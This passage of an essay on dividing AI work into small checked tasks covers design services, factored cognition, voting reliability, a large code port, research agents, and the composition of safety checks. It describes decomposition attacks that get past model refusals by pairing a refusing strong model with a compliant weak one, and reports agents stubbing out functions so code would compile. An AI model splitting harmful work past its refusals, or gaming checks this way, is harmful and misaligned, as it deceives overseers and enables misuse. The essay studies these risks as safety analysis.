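### Design as proposing, testing and selecting

Drexler calls his model Comprehensive AI Services. "Comprehensive" means that the services together can perform any task people want done, including developing new services. Chapter 26 of his report applies the model to engineering design. This is a hard case because a good design system must understand the world, make plans and talk to people, which are the abilities that make an AI agent dangerous.

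He divides the job into a series of services. One talks to the users and turns their words and sketches into an informal description. Another turns the description into a technical specification, which the users refine. The core of the process is a loop that proposes a design, simulates it, scores it against the specification, and tries again. A shared library stores good designs. Designs that pass a screening and beat their competitors may go into use, and experience with them informs the next round.

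For the sensor, the proposing service might produce 10,000 layouts, the simulator would predict how each performs, and the engineers would choose among the best twenty. None of these services is tasked with improving itself or bringing about some state of the world. Drexler notes that human engineers organise design in the same general way, and argues that a single AGI would therefore have to do the same jobs internally.

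Drexler extends the argument to curing cancer, a goal alignment researchers had used to show how an AGI could go wrong, for instance by kidnapping test subjects. He answers that biomedical research already consists of many different jobs, such as developing techniques, running experiments, modelling cells and allocating money, and that regulators and physicians oversee much of it. He finds it hard to imagine developers treating all of this as one task for one system to learn.

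The argument works well when people can write the specification and build the simulator. Drexler describes design as serving ends bounded in space, time and value. But a defence against a hostile AI has to withstand methods that nobody has thought of yet, so an adequate simulator would have to simulate that AI too. Drexler also says that the methods for combining diverse subsystems differ substantially from those for designing a circuit or an aircraft structure. His model therefore still needs somebody to design the overall architecture as a separate, specialised job.

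For strategy, he answers that people should keep making the decisions. An AI system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and people usually have time to choose among them. Officials would still make the choice, but an AI service would search for the strategies, and Yudkowsky's side of the dispute thinks that the search is the dangerous part.

### Thinking in small pieces

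Thinking is less obviously made of parts than a machine is. The factored cognition hypothesis is that a group can accomplish complex intellectual tasks even if each member works on a small piece with very little context. Alignment researchers care about the hypothesis partly because some schemes for supervising AI through repeated questioning depend on it.

Ought, a nonprofit research organisation, tested one version with human participants. Owain Evans, who announced the results on LessWrong, said the experiments involved no machine learning. The participants judged short arguments for claims about film reviews. In an invented example, the claim might be that a reviewer disliked the ending. Further claims would support it, and quotations from the review would support those, forming a tree. Each participant judged one step of the tree without seeing the review or the other steps.

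This division has a sound logical basis. An argument for a false claim must contain at least one bad step, so the group can reject the argument if one person spots one, even if nobody understands the whole argument.

Ought (2020) found that people who saw only the main claim did no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones. When the group could examine one or two layers of supporting argument in pieces, it did better across a range of settings. Ought describes the analysis as exploratory and acknowledges methodological limitations.

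Doing better than chance is also not enough to be reliable. If each participant wrongly rejected a good step 10% of the time, a sound seven-step argument would survive only about 48% of the time (0.9⁷). And the participants were evaluating arguments that somebody had already divided into steps, which is easier than finding the argument.

Failures in experiments like this would also be hard to interpret. People who have never read a textbook may be unable to solve its hardest exercise in short shifts, but an AI system could work through a far larger tree of questions than any group of volunteers could.

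### Where division gets hard

Choosing the right tasks may be the hardest part of dividing a goal, because a useful list of tasks often already contains the main idea. If someone had asked a physicist in 1850 for a device that shows the bones in a living hand, the physicist could have listed many sensible tasks about lamps and lenses. Completing them all would not have produced the device, because nobody discovered X-rays until 1895.

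Some insights also seem to require one person to know all the relevant facts. Suppose the network team sees a harmless-looking burst of traffic every Tuesday, and the sensor team sees a small voltage dip at the same time. Only someone who knows both facts will suspect an attack. A single thinker also works on one subproblem at a time, as a defender of factored cognition can point out, but each new question the thinker asks can draw on everything they have noticed so far, including things they would never have thought to write down.

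The same difficulty affects handovers between workers. The engineer who designed the sensor may know from experience that it reads slightly high for a minute after a cold start. If the handover document leaves this out, the control software won't allow for it. The planner can demand longer documents, but then every worker has to learn more of the project, and the tasks become less separate.

The order of the tasks also limits how quickly the work can be done. Reviewing the programme's 3,000 tasks five at a time would just fit into two years. But if 800 of them form a chain in which each needs the result of the one before, that chain takes 800 days at one day per task. That is 70 days longer than two years, and hiring more reviewers wouldn't shorten it.

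### Errors along a chain

A good division still leaves the problem of errors. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, and the steps fail independently, the probability that 100 steps all succeed is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

One remedy is to have three workers attempt each step and take the majority answer. If each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

which is about 99.97% when p is 99%. All 100 steps then succeed about 97% of the time. For the programme's 3,000 tasks the figure falls to 41%, but five attempts per task bring it back to 97%. On these assumptions, reliability is surprisingly cheap.

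These figures hold only if the attempts fail independently. Suppose each attempt still fails 1% of the time, but half of those failures come from steps where every copy of the model makes the same mistake. The majority is then wrong on at least 0.5% of steps, and the chance of getting through 100 steps falls from 97% to about 60%. Adding more copies hardly helps, because they would all vote for the same wrong answer on those steps. Shared mistakes are likely among copies of one model because they have the same training. Different models may also share mistakes, because they often learn from much of the same text.

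An error does much less harm if the outcome is cumulative than if every piece has to work. Checking between steps also helps, since a reviewer who catches nine errors in ten and has the work redone correctly raises the original 37% to about 90%.

### A million moves without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested the voting idea on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. They used 20 disks, which require at least 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, reasoning models usually managed five or six disks but failed almost completely with more.

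In their system, each call to a small, cheap OpenAI model handled one move. The prompt contained the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the position after it. The system repeated the call for each move until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It completed the puzzle without an error.

Their formula explains why so few votes are enough. If each answer is right with probability p, competes with just one wrong answer, and needs a lead of k votes, the chance of choosing correctly is

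pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

At an error rate of one in a thousand, a lead of two votes gives only a 35% chance of a perfect run through a million moves, while a lead of three gives about 99.9%. But the chance that a single vote is correct must be above one half. If the wrong answer is more common, extra votes make the system more likely to choose it.

By the same mathematics, small pieces work better. If one call has to produce 1,000 moves at 99% accuracy per move, nearly every answer contains an error, and the answers rarely agree. According to the formula, solving the full puzzle this way is more than 10,000 times as expensive as solving it with single-move calls.

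Shared errors appeared even in this very uniform task. Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues had compared two sets of answers for 10,000 moves and found no move that both got wrong. In the full run, the first two votes were both wrong more often than they would have been if errors were independent, particularly when the system accepted very long answers or repaired badly formatted ones. The team treated such answers as signs of confusion and therefore had the system discard them. One move still needed 18 rounds of voting, and some moves had unusually high error rates for no apparent reason.

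This is strong evidence that a long chain can be reliable, but we learn little from it about how to find the chain, because the puzzle defines the moves and the researchers supplied the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight from execution and say they tested only execution with this puzzle. In early experiments on multiplying large numbers, they also had AI agents propose and vote on ways to divide the problem, and found the results promising. They leave open whether some important problems have no usable division, or none that anyone could find with a realistic amount of computing.

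### A half-million-line program in eleven days

Jarred Sumner's rewrite of Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, is closer to ordinary work. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code in the programming language Zig, and Sumner wanted it in Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that kept crashing Bun. He did this in 11 days, according to *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), using about 50 automated workflows that ran up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude at once. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used an early version of Claude Fable 5.

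The work was already mostly divided, because the old program consisted of 1,448 files. Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. He tried the process on three files before starting on the rest. For each file, one agent translated it, two others reviewed the translation for faults, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the changes but not the translator's reasoning.

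The tasks were less independent than the division into files suggested. Within about two minutes, the agents were overwriting one another's work through the shared version-control system, and Sumner banned the commands responsible. He also wanted to split the new program into about 100 units that could compile separately, but parts of the old code had circular dependencies. He needed one workflow to decide where that code should go and another to move it. This exposed about 16,000 compiler errors, which became the next list of tasks. When he asked the agents to make everything compile, they replaced some difficult functions with empty ones, so he changed the instructions again.

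At their peak, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and at first none of the code worked. Sumner could tell when the code worked because Bun already had a test suite with about a million checks. The tests were written in TypeScript, so they could run against both the old and the new program. In the two days after the first full run on the test servers, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version once every test passed on all six platforms.

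The tests still missed 19 known regressions, which the team later fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently, a kind of mistake that a translator and two reviewers based on the same model might share. Another occurred because the translated code contained a temporary value, with a note that a later phase would supply the real one, and no later phase did. As a result, Bun could store about 270,000 long file names instead of 8.4 million, and some real projects hit the limit.

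Most of this is Sumner's own account. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) searched his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found a Bun version number newer than the latest official release. This supports Sumner's statement that the tool was already using the Rust version. Sumner's estimate that three engineers would have needed about a year is hard to check. The AI work cost around $165,000 at list prices.

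### Two rejected papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a job that nobody had divided into smaller tasks. They took the main research questions from two papers that were not yet public and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's data has changed. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would for a leading conference.

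The agents did almost all of the engineering. They debugged rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, and the researchers had to fix only one software fault for them. Nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to hit errors they couldn't resolve.

But the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started well, with ideas that resembled the authors' own early approaches, but dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had set aside 42 hours for exploration and settled on a method after five. The other ruled out six approaches in 14 hours. It had 110 hours left, but it tried no new approach and wrote a paper arguing that no good method existed.

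Better checking alone probably wouldn't have saved the papers. AI reviewers repeatedly told the agents that their drafts weren't good enough, and raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they needed a different plan. (Since the agents' own reviewer rejected every draft, Kirgis and colleagues can't say whether it would have recognised a good one.)

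Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them, and the graders had answered the same questions in their own way. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, so they lean the opposite way from Sumner. The researchers repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw much the same failures. METR's more recent ratings of work that requires judgment suggest that newer models may do better.

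These cases differ most in how much of the plan existed before the AI started. The puzzle came with its moves and a strategy. Bun came with its files, a working original and a definition of success that a computer could test. The research agents had to decide what evidence would answer the question, so they had to invent the tasks as well as do them. Voting would have helped them less, because two good research plans needn't match, and several copies of the model might have abandoned the same promising idea.

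Sumner also watched his workflows and changed them when they went wrong. Kirgis and colleagues had nobody do this for their agents because they wanted to know whether AI could do the research alone. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against using an AI planner than against having people direct the sequence. Someone checking on the personas agent after five hours could have told it to go back and test the two other methods in its plan.

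A national defence programme would contain both kinds of work. Rewriting the grid's control software in a safer language is much like the Bun port, if good tests exist. Working out which attacks a cleverer enemy would try is more like the research. If the officials kept that part for themselves, thousands of quick AI workers might spend much of the two years waiting for people to think of the right thing to ask.

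## Whether safe steps make a safe whole

Assumption 3 is that if every task in a sequence passes its safety check, the outcome of the whole sequence is safe. But even if the officials think of the right tasks and the engineers correctly judge the safety of each task's result, the finished defence might still do the kind of harm the checks were meant to prevent.

### Accumulation and interaction

Small risks add up in the same way as the chances of overlooking a dangerous use. Passing a safety check usually means that a task's risk is low, not that it is zero. If the programme runs 200 independent tasks, each with a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm, the chance that at least one of them does so is

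1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

Whether or not the tasks are independent, the chance that at least one causes harm can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, which is 20%. The officials can therefore choose a total risk and divide it among the tasks. If they accept a 1% chance of harm over all 3,000 tasks and divide it equally, each task may carry a risk of one in 300,000. It would be hard to show that a task is that safe. To be 95% confident from experience alone, the officials would need about 900,000 comparable tasks without a failure.

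A budget like this doesn't cover interaction, where steps that each carry zero risk alone cause harm in combination. For example, bleach mixed with an ammonia cleaner gives off toxic gas. Testing each bottle separately wouldn't detect that gas, and adding the two results would give a risk of zero.

In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) proves that two AI systems can each be unable to reach a forbidden capability alone and still reach it together. He describes systems by their capabilities, together with rules stating that anyone who has all of certain capabilities also gets another. Applying the rules until they add nothing new shows what a system can reach. Suppose one task gives the programme a tool that can switch off any substation remotely, but only with a master code, and another task recovers the lost code. The two results together can black out the country, though neither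 can alone. Three capabilities and one rule are enough for this to happen. It couldn't happen if every rule had a single precondition, because one of the two systems could then have reached the forbidden capability alone.

Spera acknowledges that the mathematics isn't new, and that security researchers have studied combinations of harmless permissions for decades. He works for a company and has a provisional patent on his checking method, so he has a commercial interest in the problem. He examined 900 records of AI systems using several tools, and found that 42.6% contained a step that needed more than one earlier result at once. Such steps are evidently common in everyday work, but the figure doesn't measure how often they lead to danger.

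*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves a related result about lists of approved AI agents. Suppose some agents are keys and others are boxes, and the only danger is a box together with its own key. Each key is harmless with any box but its own, so a list that allows every harmless pair must include every key and every box, and therefore also allows each box with its own key. A list that left out all the boxes would be safe, but it would ban many harmless pairs.

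Reviewers who tried to examine combinations of 3,000 results would face about 4.5 million pairs and 4.5 billion groups of three. Most would combine unrelated results, and somebody would have to know which results are related.

### What a hundred harmless answers give away

Privacy researchers have worked out the mathematics of both failures in detail. Suppose a company announces that 417 of its employees have diabetes. One person joins, nothing else changes, and the company announces that the number is now 418. Neither count alone reveals whether a particular employee has diabetes, but anyone who knows who joined can compare the two and learn that the new employee does.

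Differential privacy is the standard remedy. The company adds random noise to each count, so an announcement of 420 might come from a true count of 417 or 418. A number called epsilon (ε) limits how much one person's data can shift the odds of any answer. Steinke (2022), in *Composition Basics*, gives the definition. For any answer, and any two databases that differ only in one person's data,

e^(−ε) ≤ P(answer from the first database) / P(answer from the second) ≤ e^ε

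If ε is 0.1, the ratio can be at most about 1.1. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that you have diabetes could become at most 52.5% sure after seeing the answer.

Now suppose the company answers 100 questions, with fresh noise each time. The probability of the whole series is the product of the separate probabilities, so the ratios multiply, which means the epsilons add. The total epsilon is 100 × 0.1 = 10. The permitted ratio therefore grows from about 1.1 to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the same observer could become more than 99.99% sure.

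This is an upper limit, and an observer would need extraordinary luck to reach it. In Steinke's example, the noise in every answer has to fall on the same side, which for 100 answers has a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. If the company tolerates a tiny probability δ that the guarantee fails, it can use a tighter bound for k answers:

½kε² + √(2 ln(1/δ) kε²)

With δ at one in a million, this gives about 5.8 for the 100 answers, a ratio of about 320, so the observer could still become 99.7% sure. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2015), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, worked out exactly how quickly the guarantee weakens, including when the questioner chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers.

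The two exact counts were harmless separately but revealed everything together. With noise, each answer has a known privacy loss and the losses add up, so the company can stop answering when the total reaches its limit. The noise also makes the answers less accurate. To keep the total at 0.1 over 100 answers, the simple rule of adding losses requires 100 times as much noise in each answer as a single answer would need.

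Too little noise gives almost no protection, as Dinur and Nissim showed in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* (2003). Suppose 100 people each have a secret yes or no. An attacker can ask how many people in any group have a yes, and each answer may be wrong by up to 5. If the attacker asks about every group, any list of secrets that fits all the answers to within 5 must be right about at least 80 people.

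To see why, suppose the list were wrong about more than 20 people. At least 11 of those errors would go the same way. Say the list has a no for 11 people whose secret is yes. The attacker asked about that group. The true count was 11, so the answer was at least 6, but the count from the list is 0. The attacker would have rejected the list because it misses the answer by more than 5.

Asking about every group takes 2¹⁰⁰ questions, which is impossible in practice. Dinur and Nissim also found an attack that needs a number of questions only proportional to the number of people. It works if the errors are well below the square root of the number of people, which is 100 for a database of 10,000. The US Census Bureau demonstrated in 2018 that such attacks work in practice, and it adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census as a result (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, *The Theory of Reconstruction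 Attacks*, 2020).

A company called Aircloak tried a less restrictive defence in its query system, Diffix. The company blocked the attacks it knew about, kept answers as useful as it could, and paid outsiders who found new attacks. *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice* describes how researchers broke the system during the company's bounty programmes. Reviewers who compare each new result with a list of known dangerous combinations would rely on much the same defence.

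### From databases to language models

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) applies this mathematics to a language model's answers. It describes someone who wants a forbidden answer but never asks for it, and instead asks harmless related questions and combines the replies. A jailbreak, by contrast, tricks the model into producing the forbidden text itself, which an output filter could catch.

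Their measure of leakage depends on how probable the questioner considers the correct forbidden answer before and after the conversation:

leakage = p(after) × log( p(after) / p(before) )

Using natural logarithms, a rise from 10% to 90% scores about 2. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold but scores only about 0.02, because the questioner still knows almost nothing.

Glukhov and colleagues prove that if a filter keeps the expected leakage from any single answer below ε, then k answers leak at most kε plus a term for how much the answers depend on one another. The first term measures accumulation and the second measures interaction. The interaction term disappears under some conditions, such as when the answers are independent given what the questioner believed at the start. But it can be large when one answer gets its meaning from another, as the two diabetes counts do, and then limiting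 the leakage from each answer doesn't guarantee that the whole conversation is safe.

They also describe a filter that withholds answers at random. If the most revealing answer would leak 0.5 and the limit per answer is 0.01, the model can reply only 2% of the time. An honest user who needs the same facts loses 98% of the benefit. They prove that any filter that limits leakage also limits what honest users can learn, unless what those users want to know has little to do with the forbidden subject.

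Glukhov and colleagues tested the idea with multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry. A small model broke each question into harmless ones, put them to a larger model with a safety filter, and used the replies to choose an answer. With one of the two small models they tried, the average leakage in biology was 0.95, against 0.43 for an established jailbreak method, and the filter raised fewer alarms. In chemistry, the difference with that model was too small to be statistically significant. Choosing the right option in a test is also much easier than building a weapon. (Later experiments combine several models for more practical kinds of misuse.)

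The questioner in this work is malicious, but the theorem doesn't depend on that. A planner who orders 3,000 harmless results also obtains whatever follows from them together.

### Secure systems that leak when connected

Computer security researchers encountered this problem in the 1980s, when they wanted to build large military systems from parts they had already verified. One desired property was noninterference, which roughly means that the public can learn nothing about secret activity from a system's output. McCullough (1988) showed in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* that two systems can each have such a property while the system formed by connecting them lacks it.

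A small example with two offices shows how this can happen. Office A holds a secret, either 0 or 1. Each office flips a coin, records the result as 0 or 1, and sends that number out over a classified line. Each then adds up all the classified numbers that came in or went out, and publishes only whether the total is odd or even. Since nobody outside sees the coin, an office's announcement is as random as the coin and reveals nothing.

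Once the classified lines are connected, each office receives the other's coin. Office A's total is then the secret plus both coins, and Office B's is just the two coins. Each office announces whether its total is odd or even. The secret is 1 if the announcements differ and 0 if they match. Neither office has broken its rules, and each announcement is still random on its own.

The leak occurs only if the systems are connected in both directions. If A sends its coin to B but B's coin goes somewhere else, B's coin still hides the answer. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that this holds for noninterference generally, so secure systems stay secure when they are connected without feedback. But a programme can't easily avoid feedback. The engineers who test the control software will send the sensor team a list of changes, and the new sensor will require changes to the software.

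Stronger properties do survive feedback. McCullough (1990) proves in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* that connecting systems with one such property, called restrictiveness, produces a larger system that also has it. McLean (1994) shows in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* that, of several secrecy properties, some survive only one-way connections and a few also survive feedback. Mantel (2002) found security properties that appear only after composition, so the whole can be more secure than its parts. Whether a property composes therefore depends on the exact property and how the parts are connected.

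These theorems are about secrecy, and a power grid can fail in many other ways. Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor who has worked for decades on the safety of aircraft, spacecraft and industrial plants, makes the corresponding argument for engineering in general. She argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) that "safety is a system property, not a component property", and that engineers therefore have to control it at the system level.

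One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which crashed in 1999. The most likely explanation is that its landing legs produced brief false signals as they unfolded, and the software treated one as a touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the surface. Engineers knew that legs of this kind could produce such signals, and both the legs and the software had worked as specified.

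Leveson (2004) notes that most accident models describe a chain of events, which works well for accidents caused by broken physical components and for relatively simple systems. The 18% calculation takes the same approach because it counts the tasks that go wrong, and for the lander that count would have been zero.

### When safety does compose

Leveson's method starts from the whole system. *System safety engineering* (2014) explains that engineers first identify constraints that the system must never break. At the pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, where a gas leak killed thousands of people in 1984, one constraint would have been that the chemical methyl isocyanate must never touch water.

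A sequence of steps is safe as a whole if a condition that rules out the harm is true at the start and every step preserves it. The condition then remains true after any number of steps, so the harm can't occur.

Suppose a bridge can hold 40 tonnes. An attendant who admits any lorry weighing 10 tonnes or less is checking each step, but the fifth lorry may still bring the bridge down. A second attendant preserves a condition by admitting a lorry only if the total on the bridge will stay at or below 40 tonnes. Both check one lorry at a time, but the second also needs to know how much weight is already on the bridge.

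Even the second rule fails if the bridge has an attendant at each end and they don't talk. With 30 tonnes on the bridge, each may correctly conclude that there is room for one more lorry, and if both let one on, the total becomes 50. The programme would run the same risk if it reviewed five tasks at a time and each reviewer saw only the results approved by that morning.

Sometimes engineers can build the condition into the equipment. Certain radioactive solutions can start a chain reaction if too much of the liquid comes together. *System safety* (2018) contrasts training workers to follow handling rules with storing the liquid in containers that can't come close to each other. With such containers, nobody has to foresee every sequence of movements, because no sequence breaks the condition.

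The other way to make safe parts add up to a safe whole is to state what each part assumes about the rest and what it guarantees in return. For the lander, the leg team could have written, "The legs may send a false signal when they unfold." The software team could have written, "We assume that a signal means the spacecraft has landed." Anyone who read the two statements together would have seen the conflict. If every part's assumptions follow from the others' guarantees, engineers can often establish that the whole works without re-examining each part's internal design.

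Computer scientists have a formal version of this method, the Abadi-Lamport composition principle. McLean explains why it doesn't cover secrecy. The principle applies to properties you can check on a record of a single run, such as whether the bridge was ever overloaded, but secrecy also depends on what else could have happened. You can't tell from a record of one announcement by Office A whether the office could have announced the same thing with a different secret.

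Guarantees also cover only the harms that somebody thought to write down. Spera points out that in his example neither part breaks a guarantee, but together they produce a capability that neither had. He suggests tracking every capability a system can reach from those it already has, including those just one step away. A computer can do this quickly for a given set of rules. The programme could make this a condition and refuse any result that would bring a forbidden capability within reach. But the computer needs the rules first, and research often consists of discovering new ones. Nobody could have included the garage bomb from Wentworth's story in the rules before somebody understood how the generator could become a bomb.

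### "No decisive advantage" as the condition

The officials might instead require that nobody has a decisive strategic advantage, in Bostrom's sense, after any task. If this stayed true throughout, the sequence couldn't end with its operators taking over. This requirement wouldn't prevent accidents, or harm from designs that anyone could copy.

Requiring that no single task give anyone a noticeable advantage wouldn't stop a large advantage from building up over many tasks. If each of 3,000 tasks makes the programme 0.1% stronger relative to its rivals, it ends up about 20 times stronger (1.001³⁰⁰⁰). Some laws judge a series of small steps by its total effect for this reason. Reviewers would have to assess the programme's whole position after every task, and they can't measure that position directly.

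The programme's lead can also grow because a rival's project fails, so no set of checks on the programme's own tasks can guarantee that the condition stays true.

Timing is also a problem if the defence is a threshold outcome, because the condition then holds until the last piece is in place. Checking what the programme could quickly build from everything it already has, as Spera does with capabilities, would be safer but would stop the work much earlier.

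The condition might also rule out the goal itself. A country with a defence that no rival can match could attack others with much less fear of retaliation. If this amounts to a decisive advantage, the programme must either break the condition or stop before it succeeds. Other decisive outcomes don't have this conflict. If every country secured its own grid, for example, the balance between them would stay much as it was. The condition is therefore much better suited to an outcome that many countries reach together than to one that a single country reaches first.

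The officials could settle for something easier to verify. For instance, they could send every design to partner governments before the next task begins, or build the system so that no single government can switch it on. Inspectors could confirm either measure after each task, however long the sequence became. But a partner may lack the factories to use the designs, and a group of governments that jointly controls the system could still dominate everyone outside the group.

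## Misuse that combines safe models and harmless-looking requests

People who want to misuse AI have a strong reason to look for gaps in safety checks, so their attempts are a useful test of checks that review one step at a time. They try to assemble a forbidden result from permitted ones, like the questioner that Glukhov and colleagues describe.

If the attempts succeed, that is evidence against assumption 3, because every part passed and the combined result was still harmful. Success would also be some evidence for the hopeful half of the proposal, that small tasks can together produce something no single task would have produced.

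### Two models that are safe alone

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2025) tested this with pairs of AI models in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. In each pair, the strong model was a commercial system trained to refuse harmful requests. The weak model was less capable but less likely to refuse them, and anyone could download and run it.

In their threat model, which defines the attacker and what counts as success, the attacker has a set of models. In each round, the attacker looks at everything the models have produced so far, then picks one model and sends it a request. The attacker wins as soon as an output passes a fixed test for the forbidden result, and loses if none does within a given number of rounds. Jones and colleagues call a model safe for a task if it can't accomplish the task by itself, which is what developers usually test. If the set contains only one model,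 the threat model reduces to that usual test.

The attacker also has to be limited. Someone who could write the forbidden result unaided could have any model copy it out, and we would learn nothing about the models. Jones and colleagues name two situations in which a limit is realistic. The attack may have to run automatically, with a strategy the attacker fixed in advance, or the models may be better at the work than any person. Jones and colleagues mostly studied the first situation, but the second is closer to the national programme, which would use AI for work its engineers couldn't do.

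They tried to produce four kinds of forbidden result. For realistic nude images and code with a deliberate security flaw, people decided in advance how to divide the work, giving the hard but harmless part to the strong model and the easy but harmful part to the weak one. For hacking scripts, and for tweets meant to turn particular users against a politician, a weak model divided the work. It proposed harmless tasks related to the forbidden one, the strong model solved them, and the weak model then attempted the forbidden task with those solutions to refer to.

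The strong models were OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 and three versions of Anthropic's Claude 3. The six weak models were three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, two models from the French company Mistral, and the image generator Stable Diffusion.

The table gives some of the success rates that Jones and colleagues report. They tested each model alone in two ways: with a direct request and, where possible, with the same model doing every part of the divided task. The table shows the higher of the two rates.

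| Forbidden result | Weak model | Strong model | Weak alone | Strong alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed code | Llama 2 70B | Claude 3 Opus | 3% | 0% | 43% |
| Flawed code | Mistral 7B | Claude 3 Opus | 24% | 0% | 50% |
| Flawed code | Mixtral 8x7B | Claude 3 Opus | 25% | 0% | 31% |
| Nude images, everyday activities | Stable Diffusion | DALL-E 3 | 4% | 0% | 14% |
| Nude images, unrealistic settings | Stable Diffusion | DALL-E 3 | 2% | 0% | 30% |
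| Hacking scripts | Mixtral 8x7B | Claude 3 Opus | 11% | 2% | 22% |

The tweet experiments used only one pair of models, Mistral 7B and Claude 3 Opus, which together did better than either model alone in every setting. The improvement was 5% for tweets aimed at one user and 33% for tweets that had to work on two users at once.

Splitting the coding work into parts didn't help much when one model did every part. Llama 2 70B's success rate rose from 2% to 3%, and Mistral 7B's fell from 24% to 17%. When two models were paired, the success rate usually rose if either model was more capable. One exception was that the middle-sized Llama 2 reached only 4% with Claude 3 Opus, while the smallest reached 10%.

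The Llama 2 70B result is the clearest demonstration because each model's success rate was close to zero alone. Mistral 7B produced working but flawed code about a quarter of the time without help, so it was not very safe to begin with.

The experiment has several weaknesses, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge most of them. GPT-4 judged whether the code and scripts would work, which some of the researchers struggled to do without AI help. GPT-4 also played the Twitter users, so no real person's opinion changed. The researchers graded the images by hand, without knowing which system had produced each one. They used AI to invent the coding and hacking tasks, each of which fitted into a single program. Grading errors could easily account for a few percentage points, but probably not for a jump from 3% to 43%.

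### Difficult but harmless, harmful but easy

A biscuit jar sits on a high shelf. A tall guest could reach it but won't take biscuits without permission. A small child would take them but can't reach. The child asks the guest to put the jar on the table, and the guest does so, seeing nothing wrong with moving a jar. The child can now take the biscuits, even though testing the guest and the child separately would have shown the biscuits to be safe every time.

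The Claude models, which were the stronger ones, almost always refused to write the flawed code, and the two larger Claude models refused at least 96% of the hacking tasks. The Mistral models answered 99% of the hacking requests but usually got them wrong. A tester who tries either kind of model alone records a failure, and may not notice that the strong model failed because it refused and the weak one because its answer was wrong.

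A pair can't complete every task. Suppose we rate each step of a task for difficulty from 1 to 10, and the strong model can do any harmless step up to 9, while the weak model can do any step, harmful or not, up to 5. The pair can complete a task made of a harmless step rated 9 and a harmful step rated 4, but not one that includes a harmful step rated 7, because the strong model refuses that step and the weak model isn't capable enough. If somebody later publishes a weak model that can do steps rated 7, a pair that uses it can complete this task too, with the same strong model.

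A developer therefore can't rule out this kind of misuse by testing a model before release, even if the test is perfect. Jones and colleagues conclude that developers have to keep reassessing a model for as long as people can use it, because each new system can be combined with the old ones.

They think it would be both too strict and too lax to define a safe model as one that always refuses to produce harmful output, as a critic might propose. Under that definition, a spell-checker would be unsafe because it will correct a threatening letter, while a new commercial model would be safe even if it gave today's downloadable models a dangerous ability they had never had. They would rather treat safety as a property of all the available models together. Spera's proof describes this kind of interaction, and here willingness is one of the two things that must be combined.

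The developer of the strong model is also badly placed to notice the problem. People can run the weak model on their own computers, so the developer sees only the harmless share of the work. (Some proposed countermeasures would therefore look across many accounts and companies.)

### What later work found

The language models in this experiment date from 2024 or earlier and are far less capable than the ones people use now, but later work has found the same pattern. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on 50 hazardous biology questions. Asking GPT-5 directly produced the right answer about 1% of the time, while pairing it with a small downloadable model produced the right answer 45% to 51% of the time.

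Some of those answers will have been lucky guesses, since the questions were multiple choice. But the researchers kept only questions on which several less restricted models all agreed, and they treated the agreed answer as correct. Those models would therefore score close to 100%, so the attacker still lost about half of the answers because of GPT-5's refusals.

Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, found that harmless outputs from a safeguarded model could help a downloadable model close about 40% of its gap in hazardous chemistry capability with an unrestricted commercial model. Checking models and requests individually seems to reduce what an attacker can get by a useful amount, but nowhere near to zero.

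The model in the pair that complies with harmful requests is easy to find. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people can remove safeguards much more easily from open-weight models, which anyone can download, than from other models. Open-weight models are also no longer very weak. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put them less than a year behind the leading closed models and said the gap had narrowed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the gap at only several months.

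A small gap between the two models makes the pair more powerful, since the willing model can take on harder steps, but it also makes the pair less necessary. An attacker who waits several months may be able to download a model that does the whole job, so the strong model mainly gives the attacker a head start. That probably matters little for most crimes. It could matter a great deal to somebody pursuing a decisive outcome, because the period in which only a few actors have AGI might be as short as three months, according to Yudkowsky.

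### An espionage campaign made of small jobs

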